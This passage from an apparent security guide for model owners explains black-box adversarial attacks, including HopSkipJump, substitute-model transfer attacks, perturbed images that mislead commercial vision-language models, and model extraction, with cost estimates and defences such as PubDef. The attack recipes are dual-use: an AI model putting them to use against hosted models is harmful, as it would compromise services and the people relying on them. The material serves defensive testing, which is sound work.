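Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejected moves too. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** Take a point with the wrong label and the original image, and test the point halfway between them. Keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
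2. **Estimate the direction.** Make many tiny random moves from the boundary point. Add up the directions that produce the wrong label and subtract those that produce the right one.
3. **Jump.** Move from the boundary in the estimated direction, further into the wrong class. If the new point has the right label, halve the jump until it doesn't. Then go back to the first step.

The estimate in the second step is

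v = (1/B) Σ φ(x_b + r·u_b) u_b, with the sum running over B random directions u_b.

Because b has two uses, we write p instead of x_b for the boundary point, so the attacker tests p + r·u_b. The radius r is tiny, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The formula resembles the one for NES, but with a yes-or-no answer in place of each score.

The toy model shows why the attacker must first find the boundary. The attacker can start from (0, 1, 0), which the model labels "negative", and search the line between it and (1, 1, 1) to find the boundary at (0.8, 1, 0.8), where the score is zero. From there, raising the first feature by 0.01 gives "positive", raising the second gives "negative" and raising the third gives "positive", so three labels reveal the three signs. At (1, 1, 1), the same small changes would all have returned "positive".

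Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, as r shrinks, the direction of this estimate's average approaches that of the true gradient. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly near the boundary. Because it concerns the average over all directions, it doesn't establish how many queries a usable estimate needs. In their experiments, the attack needed significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack and the label-only method of Ilyas and colleagues.

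*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, also ranks HopSkipJump above the Boundary Attack on success rate and on the size of the change. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that saves queries by comparing pairs of directions against an approximate boundary instead of locating the boundary precisely. The paper reports significantly better results than four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

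### Query counts at the same budget

The table compares attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, where ε is the largest change allowed to any feature. The first three rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who tested Square Attack against earlier methods such as SignHunter and Bandits. The remaining rows come from Ilyas and colleagues. Costs and times are for the median attack on the illustrative service, with one query sent at a time.

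| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong class | 99.7% | 24 | $0.02 | 24 seconds |
| SignHunter | All scores | Any wrong class | 99.0% | 95 | $0.10 | 1.6 minutes |
| Bandits | All scores | Any wrong class | 96.6% | 218 | $0.22 | 3.6 minutes |
| NES | All scores | A chosen class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $11.55 | 3.2 hours |
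| NES, top score only | Top class and its score | A chosen class | 93.6% | 49,624 | $49.62 | 13.8 hours |
| NES, label only | Top class | A chosen class | 90% | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 31 days |

ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump don't fit in this comparison because they keep shrinking the change instead of stopping once it is within a fixed ε. The gap between Square Attack and NES is weak evidence of which method is better, since reaching one chosen class out of 1,000 is much harder than reaching any wrong one.

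For a chosen class, hiding the scores raised the number of queries by a factor of about 234. That factor is a useful guide to how much scores helped attackers in 2018, but it overestimates the protection an owner would get by withholding them now, because later label-only attacks are more efficient. All the counts in the table date from 2018 and 2019, so an owner should assume that a current attacker needs fewer queries.

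### What theory says about the minimum

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for a provable minimum number of queries that any attack would need, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The hypothetical attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the kind of data, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not which examples the owner trained the model on or any random choices made in training. The attacker sends yes-or-no queries and must then commit to a plan for changing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker, with 99% probability, cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

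Their main bound comes from counting. After q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q different sets of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a fraction P of the models that training might have produced. All the plans together then cover at most a fraction 2^q·P, and this has to be at least 0.99. Therefore

q ≥ log₂(0.99/P).

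If the eight possible sign patterns of the toy model are equally likely and each plan works for only one of them, P is 1/8 and the attacker needs at least three queries, one for each yes-or-no fact that the blind attacker was missing.

The logarithm makes the bound weak. Even if no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible models, the bound guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee 10,000, the owner would have to show that no plan works against more than about one in 2^10,000 of them.

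Głuch and Urbanke obtained stronger results for a few artificial tasks. In one, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, and the data lie on two parallel lines in a plane, one for each class. The number of queries needed to reach a fixed share of the possible errors grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because the attacker can infer little about distant parts of the boundary from any one part. If the classifier instead separates the same two classes with a straight line, the attacker can find two points on that line by bisection and so work out the whole boundary, however much data the owner used.

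In the second task, the data lie on two spheres, one inside the other, and a simple neural network separates them with an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d, the number of features. They prove this for a simplified pattern of errors and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They also expect that about d² queries would be enough, since it takes about that many numbers to describe the ellipsoid.

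Another theorem relates the minimum number of queries to the model's accuracy. It assumes that each point near the data is rarely misclassified when the owner trains the model on a fresh sample. If the ordinary error rate is δ and the error rate under a fully informed attack is η, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/3Cδ) queries, where C measures how unevenly errors fall on different points. An earlier experiment with the two spheres estimated δ at 10⁻²⁰ and η at one half. With C = 1, an attacker would need at least about 64 queries against this extremely accurate classifier.

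Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The number of queries it guarantees an attacker will need is proportional to s/(√d·ε), where s is the distance between the classes, d is the number of features and ε is the size of the change the attacker makes. For an image with 268,203 features, √d is about 518. Ignoring the constant in the formula, the defence would therefore guarantee ten queries only for changes smaller than s/5,180.

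None of these results gives a useful minimum number of queries for a real image network behind an API, so an owner who needs a figure has to measure it. The results also involve a different task from the experiments. Their attacker must learn enough to fool the model on many inputs without further queries, while Square Attack can send new queries for each image. The results also apply only to yes-or-no answers, and a single score can carry much more information.

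### How to cost an attack

The owner can measure the figure on a private copy of the model, without paying for queries. The calculation has six steps.

1. **Define success.** Decide whether the attacker needs one particular wrong class or any wrong class, how large a change would go unnoticed, and what the service returns. These choices account for the range in the table from 24 queries to 2.7 million.

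2. **Measure queries per success.** Run the best current attacks that fit those conditions, through the same pre-processing and with the same rounding of scores as customers get. Include the queries spent on failures, which published averages often leave out. For example, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on the Inception-v3 images it fooled, but used all 10,000 on the 0.3% it didn't. With those included, each success cost about 227.

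3. **Count the inputs to be fooled.** Someone who wants to get one banned picture past a filter may need a single success and can reuse the result. A seller who uploads a thousand prohibited listings needs a thousand. Use the mean for large numbers, because the median hides the expensive cases. If the attacker doesn't care which inputs succeed, use the cheapest ones, since a sensible attacker will give up early on the others.

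4. **Work out the money.** Multiply the total number of queries by the price, after subtracting any free allowance. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, the image service Clarifai gave away the first 2,500 predictions and then charged at least $2.40 per thousand. At 227 queries each, the free allowance would have covered 11 images. An attacker who can open several accounts gets several allowances.

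5. **Work out the time.** Divide the total number of queries by the query limit, then check whether response time slows the attack further. NES and HopSkipJump can send the queries for one estimate all at once. Square Attack and the Boundary Attack have to wait for each answer before choosing the next query, but they can attack many images side by side.

6. **Compare the result with what the attacker stands to gain.** A cost of $25 per image may deter a prankster, but not someone who expects to make thousands of dollars from a single fraudulent document.

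Query limits can be high. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attacker could send the 536,406 queries needed for one full gradient in about five hours, compared with 6.2 days at one query a second. The next table uses this limit and the price of $1 per thousand queries to estimate the time and cost of three of the attacks.

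| Attack | Queries per image | One image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong class | 227 | $0.23, 4 minutes | $227, 2.1 hours |
| NES, chosen class | 24,780 | $25, 14 minutes | $24,780, 9.6 days |
| NES, label only, chosen class | 2.7 million | $2,700, 25 hours | $2.7 million, 2.9 years |

The last row uses a median because Ilyas and colleagues give no mean for that attack, so the true cost of a thousand images was probably higher. The costs in the table also apply only if the service doesn't detect the stream of nearly identical images and block the account.

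An owner should leave a wide margin below the measured figure and repeat the test as attacks improve. In 2017, ZOO allowed up to 384,000 queries to make a network misclassify a photograph. Two years later, Square Attack averaged 197 on the same type of network. The size of the change to the photograph was measured differently for each attack, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but a 2017 estimate of the queries needed would have been badly out of date by 2019.

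These estimates also assume that the attacker starts with only API access. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention a variant of the Boundary Attack that uses the gradient of a similar model as a guide and needs significantly fewer queries. An attacker with a similar enough model might not need any queries.

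## Checking for attacks prepared on a similar model

An attacker can avoid most of the queries described in the last section by finding or training a substitute model for the same task. They use the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples, then send these to the hosted service. Some of the examples usually fool the hidden model too, a tendency known as transferability.

Transfer attacks weaken the case for hosting more directly than query attacks do. The attacker works in private, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance's detector, and may send the service only one input. Limiting queries or charging for them won't stop an attack that needs only one.

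### Why a rough substitute is enough

Suppose the attacker of the toy model has a substitute with weights (0.2, −3, 1). These weights have the right signs but the wrong sizes, so the gradient-sign attack makes the same changes as before, and the resulting input, (0.85, 1.15, 0.85), fools the hidden model on the first attempt.

For linear models, a gradient-sign attack prepared on a substitute lowers the hidden model's score by

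ε · (A − D).

Here A is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden model's weights where the two models agree on the sign, and D is the same sum where they disagree. If the substitute has all three signs right, the score falls by 0.525, as before. If only the first sign is wrong, the score falls by 0.15 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 needed, though a budget just above 0.2 would be enough. If only the third sign is wrong, A − D is −0.5 and the attack raises the score whatever the budget.

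A substitute therefore has to match the hidden model on the features that most affect its output. The formula is only a rough guide for deep networks, because their gradients change from one input to the next.

### Training a substitute on the service's own answers

Attackers once needed a large labelled dataset to train a substitute. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that obstacle by having the hosted model label the data. Their attacker sees only the final class and works in five steps:

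1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a kind of model that suits the task.
3. Send the inputs to the service and record the labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
5. Make a new input from each existing one, then go back to step 3.

The new inputs come from the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x)),

where c is the label the service gave to x, F_c is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is a small step, usually 0.1. This picks out directions in which the substitute's answer is changing, where the service's labels reveal most about the boundary between classes. When the researchers added random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

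The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the training images but learned nothing about the network except its accuracy, 94.97%. A substitute that started from 150 test images produced adversarial examples that fooled the hosted network 84.24% of the time. They then trained another substitute, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It recognised only 67% of the test digits, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the hosted network. A substitute can therefore be useful for an attack even if it is a poor copy of the hidden model.

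The researchers repeated the attack on digit classifiers trained and hosted by Amazon and Google. They used two kinds of substitute, a neural network and logistic regression, which is a simpler model based on weighted sums. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial images that each hosted model misclassified.

| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
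| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |

For the 2,000-query substitutes, the researchers extended only a random selection of the images in later rounds and periodically reversed the direction of the step. This cut the number of queries by more than two-thirds and reduced success only slightly.

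At $1 per thousand queries, training the 800-query substitute would cost 80 cents. The attacker pays that once and can then prepare any number of images, whereas the query attacks in the last section need new queries for each image. The researchers also point out that several users could split the queries, which would make the attack hard to detect.

The percentages are high partly because the task was easy to attack. The changes were 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible, although people can still read the digits. Both hosted models already got about 8% of the unaltered digits wrong. The researchers had little control over the training, but they had created the models on their own accounts, so they did not attack a product that anyone relied on. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why logistic regression substitutes did so well against it. In a harder test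 on 43 kinds of traffic sign, against a network on the researchers' own machine, 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples transferred.

Like Square Attack, a transfer attack can do better than a white-box attack when the model's own gradient is misleading. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Gradient-sign examples succeeded 10.12% of the time when made on the network itself and 38.54% when made on a substitute. When they trained the network with changes of 0.3, both rates fell to about 1%.

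### Why adversarial examples transfer

The substitute's class boundaries resemble the hidden model's, and Papernot and colleagues found that the two models' gradients were correlated. This similarity is easy to explain when the substitute was trained on the hidden model's outputs, but models trained separately also share adversarial examples.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often adversarial examples made on one model fool another, using handwritten digits. They trained five models of each kind on separate fifths of the data. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. Transfer between different kinds of model varied much more. Examples made on logistic regression fooled a decision tree 87.42% of the time, while the neural network misclassified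 between 0.82% and 38.27% of examples made on other kinds of model. A vote among five kinds of model still misclassified 44.14% of the logistic regression examples.

The data may matter more than the type of model. In a later paper, described in the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples exploit "non-robust features". These are patterns that help to predict the class but that a slight change to the input can disturb. Two networks with different architectures can learn the same patterns from the same data, and then the same change will fool both. If so, hiding the architecture of a model trained on a well-known public dataset protects it less than hiding the training data would.

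In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) find that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the substitute is. The toy model's formula shows the effect of the target's vulnerability. If the hidden model's weights are large compared with its score, even an attack built on a substitute with several wrong signs can push the score below zero. Complexity matters because a very flexible substitute may have a gradient that reflects accidents of its own training. Papernot's results only partly fit this. Logistic regression was the better substitute after 800 queries, but after 6,400 the neural network was better against both services.

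*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another survey, cautions that attacks do not always transfer and that the fundamental reasons why they do are not well understood. An owner has to measure the transfer rate, because they can't work it out from a description of the two models.

### Transferring a chosen error

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has a harder task. The 2020 survey cites a large study of image classifiers in which examples designed to cause any error transferred easily to other models, but examples designed to produce a chosen class rarely produced that class on another model.

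Suppose the substitute classifies an altered photograph of a dog as a piano. The hidden model might classify it as a table, which is still a success for an attacker who only wants to avoid "dog". For the chosen error to transfer, the two models must also assign the same region of inputs to "piano". This extra requirement doesn't protect a malware detector or any other model with two classes, because there is only one wrong answer.

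Attackers can improve their chances by preparing one image against several substitutes at once (an ensemble). Suppose an attacker has three substitutes for the toy model, each with a different sign wrong. At a budget of 0.15, an image prepared on any one of them fails, leaving the hidden model's score at 0.125, 0.275 or 0.575. But each sign is right in two of the three substitutes, so a majority vote gets all three signs right, and the resulting image lowers the score to −0.025.

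This works only if the substitutes make different mistakes. If the errors in K gradients each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the gradients reduces the variance to about

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K.

Averaging ten gradients with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single gradient's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to 55%, so ten near-copies of one model are much less useful to an attacker than ten varied models.

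### Images that fool commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about pictures. Developers keep the weights of the leading commercial models secret, but anyone can download related image models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used three public versions of CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content.

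The researchers took a photograph and a second picture whose content they wanted the commercial model to report. Over 300 steps, they compared random crops of the photograph with the second picture and adjusted the photograph's pixels until the CLIP models represented the two similarly. No colour value could change by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels. Earlier attacks had spread their changes evenly over the image, with little recognisable detail, while cropping produced finer details concentrated near the centre. The researchers needed no answers from the commercial model while preparing the images.

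The attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images with GPT-4o, compared with between 2% and 42% for earlier attacks. Its success rate was also 95% on GPT-4.5, and 94% on o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Using a single substitute model instead of the ensemble reduced the success rate by about 40%.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the method and tested it on newer models. They found that the gradients from successive crops had almost nothing in common, so they averaged the gradients from ten crops at each step, for the same reason that attackers average several substitutes. They also chose a more varied set of four CLIP models.

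| Commercial model | Attack | Success rate | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 95% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Li and colleagues | 78% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Li and colleagues | 29% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 97% | 48% |

The success rate is a lenient measure. The commercial model describes the altered photograph and the target picture, another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. The last column is much stricter, because the description must contain every keyword people chose for the target picture. The success rate is the relevant figure for an attacker who only wants a picture of a dog described as some kind of tool, while the last column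 is more relevant for one who needs an exact description.

Most of these rates come from 100 pairs of images, so small differences mean little. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhao and colleagues report 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra for what appear to be the same settings. Adding two more public models to the ensemble raised the rate from 60% to 73%.

Attacks succeed much less often when the changes to the image must be smaller. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the GPT-6 models. With a limit of 4, no attack they tested exceeded 20%. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop on GPT-4o, from 95% to 82% and then 26% as the limit was lowered.

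The choice of substitute also affects the result. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran their attack using two public models at a time, all of which cut an image into square patches before processing it. With a pair that used 14-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on 94% of images against GPT-4o but only 6% against Claude 3.7. With a pair that used 32-pixel patches, it succeeded on 79% against GPT-4o and 70% against Claude 3.7. A developer who had tested Claude 3.7 with only the first pair would have concluded that it was almost immune to the attack.

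Other recent work found the same weakness. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes an attack that alters pictures and captions and asks the model whether they match. In a test with one public substitute model and 5,000 pairs, the attack succeeded on about 72% of pairs against two small GPT-4.1 models, 50% against GPT-5 Mini and 35% against GPT-5 Nano. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of altered images that misled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when submitted through their ordinary web pages. Some text prompts that get past the safety training of open language models also work on closed ones.

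### PubDef: training against public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) built a defence for a hidden model against attackers who rely on public ones. They tested it against 264 transfer attacks, made by combining 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, and assumed that the attacker would choose the best. Undefended classifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy on all three image collections, even though the attacker had neither the model's weights nor any of its answers.

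PubDef prepares adversarial copies of the training images on a few public models and then trains the hidden model on the originals and the copies together. It looks for parameters that minimise the average of

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y),

where L is the training error, y is the correct label, xᵢ is the copy made with the i-th combination of public model and algorithm, and πᵢ is the weight given to that combination. Choosing one combination at random for each training step worked about as well as more elaborate schemes.

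The public models' training mattered more than their architecture. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups: ordinary models, models trained to resist image corruption, and two groups trained to resist adversarial examples, one for changes measured by the max norm and one for changes measured by straight-line distance. They used one model from each group, or only three models when they could not find a suitable public one for the last group. Leaving out the corruption-resistant model lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on normal images by about one point.

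The table compares PubDef with the best public models of the same architecture that had gone through ordinary adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples made using the model itself.

| Images | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
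| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy was lower when the test included the rest, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Attacks prepared on four public models at once did no better than the best attack from a single model, although the researchers left more sophisticated ensemble attacks for later work.

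The results assume that the attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model, cannot run a query attack, and changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Papernot's attacker would break the first assumption with 100 images and 800 queries, at least on a task as simple as recognising digits. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could probably train a private substitute, and suggest PubDef for tasks where suitable training data is scarce or where one failed attempt gets the attacker caught.

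PubDef does little against other attacks. With 1,000 queries per image, Square Attack reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. Adding random noise as a second defence raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on normal images to 88.9%. A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. An owner who chooses PubDef over ordinary adversarial training therefore depends more on keeping the weights secret.

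### How to run the check

The owner can test for transfer more thoroughly than an attacker can, because the owner knows which public models are related to the hidden one. The test set should include:

- **The public parent**, if the owner fine-tuned an existing model, and other public models with the same parent.
- **Public models with the same architecture.** The strongest attack on PubDef's ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, came from a public ResNet-50. In one of Papernot's tests, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%, and the highest came from a substitute with the target's own architecture.
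- **Public models trained on the same or similar data.**
- **A few unrelated models** that differ in training method and, for image models, in patch size.
- **A substitute trained on the service's answers**, with as many queries as a customer could send without attracting attention.

For each model, the owner makes adversarial examples with several algorithms and several values of ε, then does the same with groups of models. As when measuring query attacks, the examples should go through the service's usual pre-processing. The owner should start from inputs that the service classifies correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks. The owner should also record separately how often the examples cause any error and how often they cause the specific error the attacker chose.

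Testers should report the success rate of the best combination, since an attacker will look for that one and an average would hide it. The number of inputs also matters, because if none of 100 works, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 inputs with no successes.

A low transfer rate may still be enough for the attacker. If 5% of examples transfer and the attempts are independent, someone who can try 14 different pictures has a 51% chance that at least one will work. Trying several versions of the same picture helps less, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

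If attacks prepared on the public parent succeed far more often than those prepared on other models, the owner can start from a less common model or add adversarial examples made on the parent to the training data, as PubDef does. The owner should repeat the check whenever someone publishes a closely related model.

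## Checking whether the model can be copied through its answers

An attacker who can rebuild a hosted model from its answers does not need to find a similar public model. This is called model extraction, and it gives a black-box attacker close to white-box access. Copying a small model may take a few hundred queries. Published methods for exact copying work only on models far smaller than the largest ones, but a rougher copy is often enough for an attacker.

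### What the copy has to match

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts extraction attacks by what the attacker wants from the copy. The most demanding goal is to recover the parameters themselves. For most neural networks this is impossible from answers alone, because different parameters can produce identical answers. For example, a network with one input and one neuron might compute 3 × max(0, 2x − 1), where the max function is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network that computes 6 × max(0, x − 0.5) gives the same answer for every x, so an attacker can't tell the two apart with any number of queries.

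An attacker can use a copy in place of the original if the two agree on every possible input, which makes them functionally equivalent. If their scores also match on every input, so do their gradients with respect to the input.

An evasion attack searches for the hidden model's mistakes, so it matters more that a copy is faithful to the model than that it is good at the task, although skill at the task is much easier to copy. If the hidden model mistakes some huskies for wolves, a faithful copy should repeat the mistake, while a copy built for accuracy should label those pictures correctly. Jagielski and colleagues call this faithfulness "fidelity" and measure it as the share of inputs on which the two models give the same label.

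The copy needs fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model, only on the inputs the attacker plans to use and on slightly altered versions of them. Papernot's substitute model for digit recognition, which Jagielski and colleagues class as a fidelity attack, worked well for evasion even though it misread many ordinary digits.

### Solving for the weights of a linear model

Some models are so simple that an attacker can recover them completely. Suppose the service that hosts the three-feature toy model returns the probability of "positive" instead of the raw score, using the logistic function:

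p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))).

The attacker can undo this by taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal f(x) = w·x + b. They send four inputs: the origin, where every feature is 0, and the three inputs in which one feature is 1 and the others are 0.

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₁ = −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |
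| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | w₃ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |

At the origin, w·x is zero, so the log-odds are b. For each of the other inputs, the log-odds are b plus a single weight, so subtracting b gives that weight. Unrounded probabilities give the weights exactly, and the three decimal places in the table give them to within about 0.002. The attacker can now calculate that (0.85, 1.15, 0.85) flips the class, and can calculate the class of any other input, without contacting the service again.

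A linear model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and each query supplies one equation:

w·xᵢ + b = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), for i = 1, …, d + 1.

Any d + 1 inputs work, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet this condition, so the attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them as one batch.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on logistic regression models trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much data the original was trained on.

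They then attacked models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, another company that trained and hosted models for customers. The copies in the table matched their targets on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
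| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

Like Papernot's team, the researchers had trained the target models on their own accounts, so they did not copy anyone's product.

Decision trees need a different method, because a tree sorts inputs into separate groups and its scores don't change smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify which group an input fell into. They changed one feature at a time and watched for a new value to find the rules that divide the groups.

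These attacks are easiest when customers send the model's features directly, as they would for a credit application. If the service computes the features from a document or photograph, the attacker must first work out how it computes them.

#### When the service returns only labels

Withholding the scores slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. In the toy model, an attacker can start at the origin, which is labelled "negative", and change one feature at a time until the label flips. It flips when the first feature reaches 2, the second reaches −1 or the third reaches 0.5. At each of these points the weight times the feature equals −b, so the weights are in the ratio 1/2 to −1 to 1/0.5, or 0.5 to −1 to 2. The attacker can't learn the overall scale from the labels, since doubling w and b changes no label, but doesn't need it. If each search covers a range four units wide, halving the range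 ten times locates the point where the label flips to within 0.004, so the attack takes a little over 30 queries instead of the four needed with scores.

Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that labels are enough to recover a linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues extended their algorithm to other types of model and made copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. For neural networks and linear models with several classes, copying from labels took up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations from scores.

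### How far exact copying reaches for neural networks

A neural network's equations are not linear, so Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary training to fit a copy to the returned probabilities. Their networks had one layer of 20 hidden neurons, the units between the input and the output. After an average of 5,410 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Later attacks recover the weights of ReLU networks directly. Each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, and the scores change at a constant rate until a neuron switches, when the slope changes abruptly. In the one-neuron example, the slope is 0 below x = 0.5 and 6 above it. With many inputs, the jump in the gradient is proportional to the neuron's weights. The attacker still has to find out on which side of the jump the neuron is active, because other neurons also contribute to the slope.

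*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes copies whose output differs from the original's by at most 2⁻⁴⁵, or about three parts in 100 trillion, on all but one in a billion inputs. The largest network it copied had about 100,000 parameters. The time its method took to find the "on" sides could grow exponentially with the size of the network. A faster method, published in 2024, let researchers attack a network with about 1.25 million parameters. These attacks require scores with 64-bit precision, far more than a customer normally needs.

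#### Recovering a network from labels

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only the model's labels, not its scores. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can use the labels to find the boundary and follow it until it bends. The angles of the flat pieces on either side of the bend contain information about that neuron's weights. By combining many bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can recover its weights up to an unknown factor. The attack works through the network one layer at a time.

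To find the side where the neuron is on, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That bend usually comes sooner on the "on" side, because a neuron that is on affects later layers. A single comparison can mislead, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many. If each comparison is right only 55% of the time, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

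The researchers tested this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers. The previous label-only attack had handled at most four neurons and would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps for this network. On a 256-core machine, the new method took about 16 hours to recover the weights and an estimated 8.5 hours to determine the signs.

This was a proof of concept, not a complete theft through an API. For each layer, the researchers assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They used the model's internals to speed up the search for bends, and did not count the time needed to match bends to neurons, which could take weeks without further optimisation. The network was also much smaller and less accurate than a commercial one. ResNet-50, an ordinary image network by today's standards, has about 25 million parameters. The network they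 tested labelled 52% of test pictures correctly, while the best models exceed 99%.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the attack is also obstructed by neurons that are on for almost every input, because the attacker sees no bend from which to recover their weights. Ignoring such a neuron causes errors that stop the attack at later layers. Waiting for it to switch off can take exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper.

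They also proposed a way round this. A neuron that never switches off acts as a linear function, so the attacker can recover its effect from the next layer without knowing its weights. The copy then gives the same answers as the original unless one of these neurons switches off. This limits exact copying but does little to prevent evasion, because a copy that behaves the same on realistic inputs is good enough.

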